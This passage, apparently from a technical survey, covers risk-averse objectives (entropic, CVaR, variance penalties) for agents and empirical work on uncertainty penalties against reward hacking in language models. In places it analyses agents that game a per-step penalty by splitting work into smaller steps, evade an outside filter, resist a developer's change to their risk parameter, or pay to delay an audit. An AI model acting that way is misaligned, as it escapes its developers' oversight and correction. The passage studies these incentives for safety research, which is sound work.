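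Even a normal posterior can lead to breakdown if it describes something the reward depends on, rather than the reward itself. Suppose an agent sets a thermostat and loses reward equal to half the squared difference, in degrees, between the setting and the user's preferred temperature. Its posterior for that temperature is normal with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. This is the one-step control problem with P = 1 and W = 4, so the limit is α = 0.25. Beyond it, the agent's best guess and a setting of 90 degrees both score minus infinity, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

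Power-law tails can appear in an ordinary case. Suppose a developer has scores from five reward models and assumes that the true reward comes from the same normal distribution as the scores. If the developer knew the variance of that distribution, the posterior would be normal. If the developer has to estimate the variance from the same five scores, the standard Bayesian posterior is a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. This distribution has power-law tails because the true variance could be much larger than the estimate, so its entropic score is minus infinity for every positive α.

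In practice the developer would probably never notice the breakdown, because any formula that averages over the five scores gives a finite number, and so does the variance rule. The developer can check for it by drawing more samples from the assumed posterior. If the score keeps falling as samples are added, it may have no finite limit.

A floor on the reward prevents breakdown, but the choice of floor can then determine the score. If the reward is at its floor with probability p, the entropic score is at most the floor plus |ln p|/α. Suppose the five scores have mean 1 and sample variance 4. The probability of reaching a floor of −100 is less than one in a million, yet with α = 0.25 that floor lowers the response's score to −43 or below. A floor of −1,000 lowers it to −906 or below. A developer should therefore use a floor only if it reflects how bad an outcome could really be. Otherwise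 CVaR or a penalty on the variance is safer.

### Dividing a task into steps

The number of steps in a task can change the effect of α even if the task stays the same. Suppose an agent works for an hour and earns reward at an unknown rate with a posterior variance of 4. Random noise adds another variance of 4 over the hour. With α = 0.25, a penalty on the total reward subtracts 0.5 for each source of variance.

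Suppose the developer divides the hour into n equal steps and applies the penalty to each. The noise in one step has variance 4/n, so the n penalties for noise still add up to 0.5. The part of the reward that depends on the unknown rate is 1/n as large in each step, so its variance is 4/n² and the penalties for it add up to 0.5/n. With 100 steps, the agent loses 0.5 for noise and only 0.005 for its uncertainty about the rate.

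In *Smooth Ambiguity Aversion toward Small Risks and Continuous-Time Recursive Utility*, Skiadas (2013) proved a general version of this for the rule of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji. As steps become very short, aversion to unknown probabilities disappears and only ordinary aversion to chance remains. Treating the steps separately ignores that an error in the rate is the same in every step.

Hansen and Miao therefore recommend making α inversely proportional to the length of a step. They explain that when the adversary changes a belief about the rate, the KL divergence is the same however short the step is, but the harm within the step shrinks with the step's length. If the penalty per unit of KL divergence is fixed, it exceeds the harm once steps are short enough, and the adversary has no reason to make the change. Multiplying α by n reduces the penalty in the same proportion as the harm.

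Hansen and Miao compare α to a discount factor, which approaches 1 for very short periods although the yearly discount rate stays the same. They therefore reject the apparent implication that the agent becomes infinitely averse as the steps become very short, but they admit that no conversion is perfect. In their version, the agent also learns the reward rate from what it earns, so a low rate reduces the current reward and also lowers the agent's estimate of later rewards. For this reason, even with the correction, the penalty in their formula rises with the number of steps. With the numbers above, it is 0.5 for a single step, 0.72 for ten steps and 0.75 in the limit.

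Hansen and Sargent (2011), in *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time*, base the adjustment for unknown quantities on how easily the adversary's changes could be detected from data, as does the detection-error rule for α. The penalty for distorting the noise needs no such adjustment, and adding one changes the problem. If this penalty is fixed and the time steps are very short, the adversary can shift only the noise's average. *New Formulations of Ambiguous Volatility with an Application to Optimal Dynamic Contracting* (2021) instead makes the penalty proportional to the length of a step, which lets the adversary change the size of the noise as well.

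For a language model, a step could be a word, an answer or a whole conversation. If a developer sets α for whole answers but applies it to rewards for single words, an error shared by all 500 words of an answer gets only 1/500 of the intended penalty. An agent that chooses its own steps could learn to avoid the penalty by dividing its work into smaller steps. Applying the penalty once, to the total reward under each possible reward model, prevents this. With discounting, the same α also has less effect on later rewards.

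### Scaling α with wealth

Investors have another reason to adjust α, because a unit of utility corresponds to a different percentage loss at different levels of wealth. In the standard model, utility is proportional to W^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where W is wealth. With γ = 3, doubling wealth divides the utility at stake in a given percentage loss by four, so a fixed α has only about a quarter of its former effect. If distrust of the expected return adds 3 to the investor's risk aversion before wealth doubles, it adds only about 0.75 afterward, and the share in stocks rises from 48% to roughly 77%.

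In 2004, Pascal Maenhout published a correction that makes α inversely proportional to the size of the investor's expected lifetime utility. The distrust then adds the same number λ to γ at every level of wealth, so the share in stocks is always (μ − r)/((γ + λ)σ²).

Pathak (2002), in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*, objects that letting α vary with utility changes the problem instead of rescaling it. With a fixed α, the investor's best plan is also the best plan against the worst model in a fixed set, which connects it to Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule. That argument no longer applies when α varies. Pathak notes that later papers let α vary for analytical convenience, and argues that anyone who wants choices independent of wealth should build this into the preferences from the start. He gets a similar result by limiting how far the adversary can distort the model at each moment.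 The investor then acts as if the expected return were lower by a fixed amount, whatever their wealth.

Balter and colleagues, including Maenhout, later gave the correction a firmer basis. They limit the adversary's total KL divergence instead of fixing the penalty per unit of divergence, and show that this limit implies a penalty that changes with wealth in the way Maenhout assumed. Their justification covers an investor who is unsure of the average return, but not one who also doubts that returns are independent from one period to the next.

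Maenhout's correction could suit an agent that manages money, but it doesn't carry over to scores learned from comparisons, which have no natural zero, so α would depend on an arbitrary constant. Letting α depend on the agent's own reward estimate is also dangerous. Suppose α is 1 divided by the estimated reward. A response with an estimate of 2 and a variance of 4 then gets a penalty of 1. If optimization finds a similar response with the same variance but an estimate wrongly inflated to 8, the penalty falls to 0.25. A developer who wants α to vary with the stakes can avoid this by tying it to something the agent can't influence, such as the value of the contract it is working on.

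## Keeping choices consistent over time

An agent that acts over many steps can apply its risk measure once to the total reward or again at each step. This choice determines whether it will carry out its own plans. A rule is time-consistent if the plan it ranks first today still ranks first at later steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) states the condition for two options that are identical until some later date. If the first option will be at least as good as the second on that date, whatever has happened by then, it must be at least as good today. Maximizing the mean reward meets this condition, but most risk-averse rules do not.

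### A plan the agent abandons

Suppose an agent does a job in two stages and judges the total reward by CVaR, here the average over the worst half of cases. The first stage is equally likely to go well or badly. If it goes well, the total reward is 20. If it goes badly, the agent can stop with a total of 4 or try a repair that is equally likely to leave a total of 0 or 10.

At the start, the worst half of cases is the half in which the first stage goes badly. Planning to repair is therefore worth 5, the average of 0 and 10, and planning to stop is worth 4, so the agent plans to repair. But if the first stage goes badly, the agent applies the same rule to the remaining outcomes. The worst half of the repair's outcomes is now 0, so the agent stops, even though its plan already allowed for the first stage going badly. An agent that foresaw this switch would give up as much as 1 point at the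 start to prevent it.

The imagined adversary explains the reversal. When the agent judges a plan by its worst half of cases, the adversary can at most double the probability of any outcome. In the first evaluation, it uses all of this allowance to make a bad first stage certain, so it has none left to make the repair look worse. If the agent evaluates again after the bad news, the adversary has its full allowance back and can use it on the repair.

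The worst-case rule across hypotheses has the same problem. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, give an example that amounts to two flips of a coin that lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. A bet costs 100 if the flips differ, and the alternative is a sure cost of 50. Before the first flip, the bet has an expected cost of 48 under both hypotheses, so the agent prefers it. Whichever way the first flip lands, the second then has a 60% chance of differing under one of the hypotheses. The bet's worst-case expected cost is now 60, so the agent prefers the sure 50, as it could have predicted before the first flip.

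### Three remedies and their costs

A developer can commit the agent to its first plan, for example by training a policy on the total reward and then freezing it. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) reports the argument that such rules are easier to specify and closer to what people mean by an acceptable final outcome. However, an agent that replans as it works will not stay committed. The committed agent is also risk-neutral about the repair after a bad first stage, just when a supervisor might want caution. After a good first stage, it is indifferent to losing 9 of its 20 points, because the worst half of cases would stay the same. Giving the mean some weight, as Brown and colleagues do, fixes this indifference.

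Another remedy is to enlarge the agent's state, meaning the information on which it bases its choices. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz review this approach. The CVaR of a total reward R over the worst fraction q is the largest value, over all thresholds η, of

η − E[max(η − R, 0)]/q

With η fixed, the agent only has to minimize its average shortfall below η, which is an ordinary planning problem if the agent tracks the reward it has earned so far. In the example, η = 20 is an optimal threshold. After a bad first stage, stopping leaves the agent 16 points short and the repair leaves it 15 short on average, so an agent that keeps its threshold chooses the repair. This approach takes more computation, because a task with 1,000 situations and 200 possible levels of accumulated reward has 200,000 states, and the developer must also search over thresholds.

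Some methods instead keep track of the current risk level, which in the example changes from the worst half to the plain average after bad news. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that a popular method of this kind can fail, in one case predicting a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a task in which no single policy of this kind is best for all three starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75%, because it would have to take three different actions in the same situation at the same risk level.

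The remaining option is to work backwards, applying the risk measure at each step to the value of the next. In the example, this rule values the repair at 0 and stopping at 4, both before and after the bad news, so the agent plans to stop and does. But the caution compounds because the worst half of the worst half is the worst quarter, and after ten such steps the rule can depend on the worst case in 1,024. Osogami (2012), in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, gives a milder example of a journey that takes an average of 18 minutes in the worst half of cases. If the traveller hears about the traffic before leaving, the step-by-step value is 21 minutes.

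Iancu and colleagues prove that, for costs that are never negative, applying CVaR at each of two steps can give up to 1/q times the value from applying it once to the total cost, where q is the fraction of worst outcomes averaged. For the worst 5%, that is up to 20 times. The gap can be larger in longer tasks. With 100 independent, normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1, CVaR over the worst 20% subtracts 14 points from the mean when applied once to the total, and 140 when applied at every step.

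Applying a risk measure step by step does not always make an agent more cautious, though. Suppose a reward has 16 equally likely outcomes in four equal groups, and the agent learns the group before the outcome. Twelve outcomes are −1. The other four are +8, two in each of two groups. The average over the worst three quarters of all outcomes is −1. Applied step by step, the same measure gives 2 for each mixed group and −1 for each of the others, which makes 0 overall. Iancu and colleagues show that a developer can guarantee at least as much caution as the original measure provides by using the worst case at the last step. Applying the measure at one step and averaging at the other guarantees no more caution than the original.

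An agent that uses CVaR step by step may also avoid information. In the example, it expects 4 points if it learns how the first stage went. If it had to decide on the repair in advance and learned only the final result, it would expect 5. It would give up as much as 1 point to avoid learning how the first stage went.

### Why the entropic form stays consistent

The entropic certainty equivalent gives the same value whether the agent applies it once or step by step. Let CE₁ be the certainty equivalent of the total reward r after some news has arrived. By definition, the average of exp(−αr) given the news is exp(−αCE₁). Averaging over the possible news gives

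E[exp(−αr)] = E[exp(−αCE₁)]

so the certainty equivalent of r is the certainty equivalent of CE₁. Actuaries call this property iterativity. An insurer that doesn't know whether a driver is careful can calculate the premium for each type of driver, then price the uncertain premium with the same formula. The result is the premium it would have calculated directly.

| Rule | Repair, valued at the start | Stop, valued at the start | Repair, after a bad first stage | Stop, after a bad first stage |
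|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the total, worst half | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| CVaR step by step, worst half | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Entropic, α = 0.05 | 10.70 | 10.44 | 4.38 | 4 |
| Entropic, α = 0.1 | 8.92 | 9.09 | 3.80 | 4 |

With α = 0.05 the agent repairs, and with α = 0.1 it stops, but in both cases it keeps to its original plan. The entropic adversary faces a penalty per unit of KL divergence instead of a fixed limit. The divergence of a two-stage distortion is the divergence in the first stage plus the average divergence in the second, so the penalty for distorting the second stage doesn't depend on how much the adversary has distorted the first.

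In 2009 Kupper and Schachermayer proved that hardly any other rule has this property. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that two periods are enough for the result. It applies to rules that meet these conditions:

- A surely better option never scores lower.
- Adding a known amount to the reward adds the same amount to the score, and a sure reward of zero scores zero.
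- Any possible loss lowers the score, however unlikely it is.
- The rule is time-consistent.
- The score at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the final total.

If new chance events can occur at every step, such a rule must be the entropic formula with a single α. This includes the mean and the worst case as limits, and α can be negative, which makes the agent seek risk. The result of Mu and colleagues on additive scores also allowed weighted averages of entropic scores with different values of α, but those averages are not time-consistent. Among coherent measures, only the mean and the worst case qualify, so CVaR does not. The variance rule also fails, but it is consistent when news changes the mean and not the variance, for example when the posterior is normal and new labels have normal noise of known size.

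The last condition is the most debatable. It requires the agent to value two cases equally whenever their final totals have the same distribution, even if chance decides a loss at the first step in one case and at the second step in the other. Beiglböck and colleagues consider this a strong requirement and replace it with a weaker one that lets the score also depend on how information arrives. The developer can then choose from a wide range of measures, including CVaR, and can use a different one at each step.

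People may want news early just because waiting is unpleasant. An agent benefits from early news only if it can act on the news, and the entropic formula already includes this benefit, because better choices raise the certainty equivalent. The stronger requirement therefore seems reasonable for an agent.

### Discounting

Many agents discount later rewards by multiplying a reward i steps ahead by δ^i, where the discount factor δ is slightly below 1. Let R be the return from the next step onward, measured in that step's units. Today it counts as δR, and the conversion for reward units gives

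−(1/α) ln E[exp(−αδR)] = δ × [−(1/(αδ)) ln E[exp(−αδR)]]

The agent must therefore use the parameter αδ to judge the problem at the next step, and αδ^i to judge the problem i steps ahead. Chung and Sobel described this recursion in 1987. With δ = 0.99, the parameter falls to 37% of its original value after 100 steps and to 0.004% after 1,000.

An agent that keeps α constant instead will change its mind. Osogami compares a 30% chance of having to pay $1,000 in one year with a 10% chance of having to pay $2,000 in two years. The discount factor is 0.92 a year and α is 0.001 per dollar. Today the agent counts the first as a $373 cost and the second as a $367 cost, so it chooses the second. Just before the first year ends, having learned nothing new about either payment, it counts the first as about $415 and the second as $425, so it now prefers the first. Multiplying α by 0.92, as the recursion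 requires, would make the costs $406 and $399, so the agent would still prefer the second.

Because the risk parameter αδ^i shrinks with each step i, the best action in a given situation can depend on how many steps have passed. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, prove that this eventually stops if there are finitely many situations and actions. For each discount factor δ, one policy is best for every α below some positive threshold. Once αδ^i falls below that threshold, the agent can follow this policy forever. If the threshold is 0.01 and the agent starts with α = 1 and δ = 0.99, this takes about 460 steps.

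From then on, the agent acts as a risk-neutral agent would. That makes sense if later rewards really matter less. But developers often choose a discount factor because it makes training more stable, and in that case they have no reason to want the agent's caution to fade.

In 1975 Porteus proposed a recursion that uses the same α at every step. Its best policy doesn't change over time, but it maximizes a different quantity. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the two criteria can rank policies differently. For tasks that always end and have no negative rewards, the best values under the two criteria differ by at most K(1 − δ), where K is an upper limit on the expected length of the task. These values are averages of an exponential and lie between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.99, the difference is at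 most 0.2 when K is 20 steps, but the bound is useless when K is 100 because it only limits the difference to 1.

Naskar and colleagues also tested two algorithms for the fixed-α recursion on a grid with a cliff, where the shortest route ran along the edge. With a risk parameter of 10, both learned to keep further from the cliff than a risk-neutral agent did.

Hansen and Sargent developed a similar recursion for economics in the 1990s. *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents* (Vitale, 2013) applied a version of it to a central bank. The risk-averse bank changed interest rates more aggressively than a risk-neutral one, and inflation varied less. A constant α therefore keeps an agent cautious over time, but that caution may lead it to act more strongly.

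### Errors that persist

Penalizing each step separately understates the risk from an error that all the steps share. Suppose a reward model has one unknown error with a standard deviation of 0.1, which affects each of 100 steps equally. Each step's reward has a variance of 0.01, so the penalty per step is 0.005α, and the 100 penalties add up to 0.5α. But the error in the total has a standard deviation of 10 and a variance of 100, so the penalty on the whole return is 50α. With α = 0.25, that is 12.5 points instead of 0.125. Discounting at 0.99 reduces the penalty on the whole return to 20α and the sum of the separate penalties to 0.22α, but the first is still about 90 times the second.

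This is consistent with iterativity, because the recursion passes the value of the whole remaining return from one step to the next, including what the agent believes about the error. Adding up separate certainty equivalents leaves that out.

Osogami shows that no utility function can fix the problem with scoring each day separately. Suppose one payment plan costs $1,000 today, and another has a 4.75% chance of costing $1,000 a day for 20 days, starting today. Many people would choose the first plan to avoid a possible bill of $20,000. But scoring each day separately puts the second plan's expected harm at no more than 20 × 4.75% = 95% of the harm from losing $1,000 today. The second plan therefore always scores better, however strongly the utility function penalizes large daily losses.

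An agent that applies the entropic formula to its whole future return can still choose wrongly if it ignores its past rewards. Known past rewards multiply every option's average by the same factor, so they don't affect the choice. But an agent with a learned reward model knows only its past scores. Its true past reward is still uncertain, and the same error affects both its past and future rewards.

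Suppose a new way of answering seems 0.05 points better per use than the default, with a shared error of standard deviation 0.1. With α = 0.25, n uses are worth

0.05n − 0.00125n²

By the agent's own risk-averse standard, using the new method n times is worth the most at n = 20, where the value is 0.5. The agent should therefore use the method 20 times and then return to the default. But if it then considers only its future return, another 20 uses again seem worth 0.5, so it continues. After 100 uses, the total is worth −7.5 by the same standard, which is worse than if it had never started.

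To avoid this, the agent has to remember its exposure to the error. With an ensemble, it can keep a running total of its reward under each model, measured relative to a reference response. With a Bayesian last layer, it can add up the embeddings of its responses relative to the reference. If Z is this sum, the variance of the total reward is ZᵀH⁻¹Z.

A developer who has to score each step separately could penalize the standard deviation instead. The penalties then add up to the right total when the error is fully shared across steps, which is 2.5 points in this example with k = 0.25. For independent errors, their sum would be ten times too large.

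### When the agent expects to learn more

For a fixed plan, the entropic penalty doesn't depend on when the agent finds out the truth. In the example, 100 uses are worth −7.5 whether the agent learns the size of the error after the first use, after the last or never. Expecting to learn it matters only if the agent can change its plan in response.

Suppose an audit after ten uses will show how much better or worse the new method is than the default. The agent will then continue with the new method for the other 90 uses only if it is better. For a cautious agent with α = 0.25, this plan is worth about 2.7 points, compared with 0.5 for the best plan without an audit. For a risk-neutral agent, the value rises from 5 points to 6.8. The cautious agent gains slightly more because the audit limits the bad case to ten uses.

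The agent's plan should also cover the case where no audit takes place, and the agent should still stop after 20 uses in that case. More scores from the same reward model can't replace an audit, because they contain the same error. An agent will be too cautious at the start if it ignores future audits, and will take too much risk if it counts on audits that never happen.

### Whether the agent would keep its risk aversion

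An agent that can change its own settings, or choose a successor, judges each change by the standard it holds now. The agent in the two-stage job would want a successor that is risk-neutral after a bad first stage. Osogami's agent would want one whose α falls by 8% a year.

A standard deviation penalty can create the same motive. If k = 0.25 and each choice has a mean gain of 0.2 with an independent error of standard deviation 1, the agent values a single choice at −0.05 and refuses it. But it values 100 such choices together at 20 − 2.5 = 17.5, so it would hand them to a successor that accepts them all. An entropic agent with α = 0.5 also values one choice at −0.05, but it values 100 of them at −5, so it has no reason to want a less risk-averse successor.

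An entropic agent that adjusts α for discounting and remembers its exposure has no reason to change α. A successor with a different α would sometimes make choices that the agent ranks lower than its own, and never ones it ranks higher. Exceptions could arise if other people respond to the agent's α, for example by making threats because they know it is cautious.

This argument applies to agents that plan with the penalized score as their goal. If a developer uses the penalty only in training, the resulting policy may have learned something else. If the developer applies the penalty as an outside filter to an agent that pursues the mean reward, the filter lowers the agent's average reward, so the agent would benefit from evading it.

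Developers may also want to change α themselves. Under the detection-error rule, an agent with a posterior standard deviation of 1 should use α = 0.51 with 25 gold labels and α = 0.26 with 100. An agent that plans with α = 0.51 would regard the later reduction to 0.26 as a mistake and might try to prevent it. Keeping α constant avoids this conflict, and the agent still becomes less cautious as labels accumulate because its posterior narrows.

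The developer could instead announce the reduction in advance and have the agent apply the lower value to any uncertainty resolved after that date. The weaker condition of Beiglböck and colleagues permits such a schedule, and the agent would follow its plans. But it would also care when uncertainty is resolved. An error with a variance of 4 would get a penalty of 1.02 points if an audit revealed it before the reduction and 0.52 points if it did so afterward. The agent would therefore give up as much as half a point to postpone the audit.

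## When pessimism reduces reward hacking

Researchers have penalized reward uncertainty in language models since 2023, and in most of their experiments the penalty reduced reward hacking. It is harder to tell how much of the reduction came from pessimism, because many of the methods also changed something else.

### Ensembles

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic study. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy answered general instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward, labelling a pair of answers to each of 46,000 prompts. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels because human judges disagree at about that rate. They then trained five small reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, and compared the mean, worst-case and variance rules.

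With best-of-N, they chose from up to 12,500 responses, which the standard formula converts to a KL divergence of 8.4. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula gives only an upper bound. For example, if a model gives just two answers, each half the time, always picking the better one produces a divergence of 0.69, however large N is.

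With clean labels, all three rules raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model. None of them overoptimized, so averaging was enough. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%, but the gold reward eventually fell under the mean rule, though not under the other two. The variance rule worked best at α = 1 and well at most other reasonable values. Using four models worked about as well as using five, and noticeably better than using three.

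The reinforcement-learning runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training language models. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. An uncertainty penalty can therefore replace most of the KL penalty, and it restricts the policy less because it applies mainly to answers on which the reward models disagree.

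With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble's scores rose about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty with weight 0.1. That weight corresponds to α = 0.2, whereas tying α to the KL coefficient of 0.01 would have given α = 100.

The design's use of randomly flipped labels favours ensembles, because such labels tend to make reward models disagree, and an ensemble detects disagreement. Human judges also make consistent mistakes, such as preferring long answers, and all five models would learn those.

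### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues used a single reward model and penalized the error a second network made in predicting features, which is large when an answer is unlike the network's training data. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote the answers, and an answer counted as good only if it was correct. They trained the second network on the model's own answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then used it unchanged on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a mix of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best N between 1 and 512, and at N = 512.

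| Test | Reward model: best N | N = 512 | With penalty: best N | N = 512 | Penalty alone: best N | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. A developer who can check some answers could also avoid most of the damage from reward hacking by sampling fewer responses. Compared with the reward model at its best N, the penalty added 3.3 points.

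A separate sweep varied the weight on the penalty from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only). Both quantities had a standard deviation of one, so at a weight of 0.8 the penalty counts four times as much as the reward. For comparison, Yu and colleagues also tried predicting the features of a randomly initialized network. These are the accuracies on GSM8K at N = 512:

| Weight on the penalty | Reward-model features | Random features |
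|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

Accuracy changes little for penalty weights between 0.6 and 1, so the method doesn't need careful tuning on this test. But the good result at a weight of 1, where the agent uses the penalty alone, is odd. If the penalty measured only errors in the reward, it would favor answers whose scores are accurate, including accurately low ones, and the agent would still need the scores to find the good answers.

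On GSM8K, the penalty alone accounts for 8.6 of the 9.8 points gained. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward model to the penalty lowers accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%. The penalty is therefore acting as a score itself, favouring answers that resemble the model's usual answers to school mathematics problems.

These typical answers were better than random ones. The tests included N = 1, which is the same as picking at random, so a random answer on BigBench-Hard was correct at most 17.3% of the time. Part of the improvement comes from formatting. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer, but some don't present it in the required form, and the penalty filters those out. A simple format check might do the same. Comparing the penalty with such a check, and with choosing the most common answer, would show how much the network adds.

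The penalty also detected reward errors. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's accuracy fell to 1.7% at N = 512, and the penalty raised it to 11.0%. Yu and colleagues think misleading patterns dominate a reward model's scores on problems much harder than its training data. Whether the penalty detects errors or favours typical answers may not matter for reasoning tasks that a model often gets right, but it matters more when the best answer is unusual, such as an original story or a new proof. A developer can check which it mostly does by running the penalty without the reward model. If it performs about as well as the two combined, it is mostly favouring typical answers.

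Their theory assumes the favourable case, in which the true reward depends on a few features that the reward model scores perfectly, and all the reward model's errors come from other features. If the two groups of features vary independently and contribute equal variance to the score, best-of-N gets only 71% of the best true reward available. With a suitable penalty, this share approaches 100% as N grows. But even without the penalty, the true reward in this theory keeps rising with N, so the theory doesn't explain why accuracy fell on GSM8K.

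### Penalizing the policy as a whole

Zhang and colleagues argue that penalizing each answer separately is too cautious. Their method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), considers every set of last-layer weights that is plausible given the data and scores the policy by the worst of them. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's answers minus that of some reference answers, φ the estimated weights, M a matrix that summarizes the training embeddings, and b the size of the plausible region. The pessimistic score is then

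gᵀφ − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

Suppose the policy gives two answers equally often, and their embeddings differ from the reference by (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Any change in the weights that lowers one answer's reward raises the other's by the same amount, so their average reward is certain. AdvPO therefore subtracts nothing, while penalizing each answer separately would lower both rewards. By the triangle inequality, AdvPO's penalty is never larger than the average of the separate penalties.

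The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences about dialogue and about summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 and human labellers compared the models' outputs. The table gives the percentage of wins and losses for the first method in each row, with ties left out.

| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each answer, against PPO | 33.5 to 27 | 50 to 30 |
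| AdvPO against PPO | 31 to 20 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5 to 25 | 55 to 39 |
| AdvPO against the penalty on each answer | 36 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
| AdvPO against a penalty from three 7-billion-parameter reward models | 29.3 to 21.9 | 60 to 33 |

The third row isolates the effect of pessimism best, because both methods use reference answers. On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses them. Most of the 57-point lead therefore came from good reference answers, though pessimism still helped on both tasks.

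Banerjee and colleagues (2025) multiply the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of its reward and leave the reward itself unchanged. The penalty for raising the probability of an answer with variance 4 is then four times the penalty for the same increase in an answer with variance 1. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO in each of seven settings, far more than most studies train and enough to measure risk directly.

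In the setting closest to ordinary practice, they trained the small language model GPT-2 on the scores of ten reward models and used a larger reward model as the gold reward. The average gold reward was about the same with both methods, 0.34 and 0.31. But only 5% of the variance-aware policies did worse than the starting policy, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. The share that did worse also fell in the other six settings, though in one it fell only from 48% to 41%.

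A stronger KL penalty overall may explain some of this. Ordinary PPO used a coefficient of 1, while the variance-aware version used the variance. In the six other settings, a language model gave each answer a range of scores, and a range of 20 points gives a variance, and therefore a coefficient, of 33. Giving ordinary PPO a coefficient equal to the average variance would show whether varying the penalty between answers matters. Those six settings also provide little evidence about reward hacking. The training reward was drawn at random from the range and the midpoint was treated as the true score, so the reward was noisy but had no consistent errors to exploit.

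### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability much more. Let w be the factor by which a policy π multiplies the reference probability of an answer. Let r̂ be the estimated reward, r the true one, and ε the root-mean-square error of r̂ on answers from the reference policy π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

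|E_π[r̂ − r]| = |E_π₀[w(r̂ − r)]| ≤ ε √E_π₀[w²]

The χ² divergence is E_π₀[w²] − 1, so it limits how far a policy's average score can exceed its true reward. A χ² penalty is therefore a form of pessimism that doesn't require estimating the uncertainty of individual answers.

Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer by at most N, so E_π₀[w²] is at most N and the average score is too high by at most ε√N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that the loss can grow at this rate, because in the worst case best-of-N falls short of the best policy by at least about 0.17ε√N. With ε = 0.1, that bound is 0.17 points for N = 100 and 1.7 points for N = 10,000. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reexamines the question under different assumptions.

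With a χ² penalty, the best policy makes w proportional to how far an answer's score is above a cutoff, and sets w to zero for answers below it. Suppose one answer scores 1 point above the cutoff and a badly overrated one scores 10 points above it. The χ² penalty multiplies the odds of the overrated answer relative to the other by 10. A KL penalty with β = 1 would multiply them by about 8,100.

Huang and colleagues prove that their algorithm achieves the best possible guarantee and does not get worse as N grows. In practice, it can be too cautious. Yu and colleagues observe that its performance doesn't fall as N grows, but that it rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They attribute this to the algorithm treating all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. It can also need many samples, as in the original experiments, which used 8,192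 per prompt.

A simpler alternative is to choose among the N answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) analyse this version in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* and stress that how well best-of-N works depends critically on the quality of the reward model.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) change the reward model itself, using a method called PET. PET starts from an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, it samples 64 answers, finds the one with the highest score and lowers that score relative to a reference answer's. The reward model must also keep predicting the human comparisons. Lowering the score makes those predictions worse if judges often preferred answers of that kind, but doesn't affect them if no comparison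 covers such answers. The weight on lowering scores, relative to predicting the comparisons, therefore works as a risk parameter. The paper uses a weight of 0.1.

They tested PET on summaries with models of about 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often the summaries were better than human-written ones. These are the win rates after PPO, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets:

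| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe reward hacking, while PET gave the best result in the table. But PET beat the usual combination of an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty by only 0.6 points. PET did worse with a KL penalty than without one, which suggests that the two together were too cautious. In direct comparisons with six other methods, PET without a KL penalty won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

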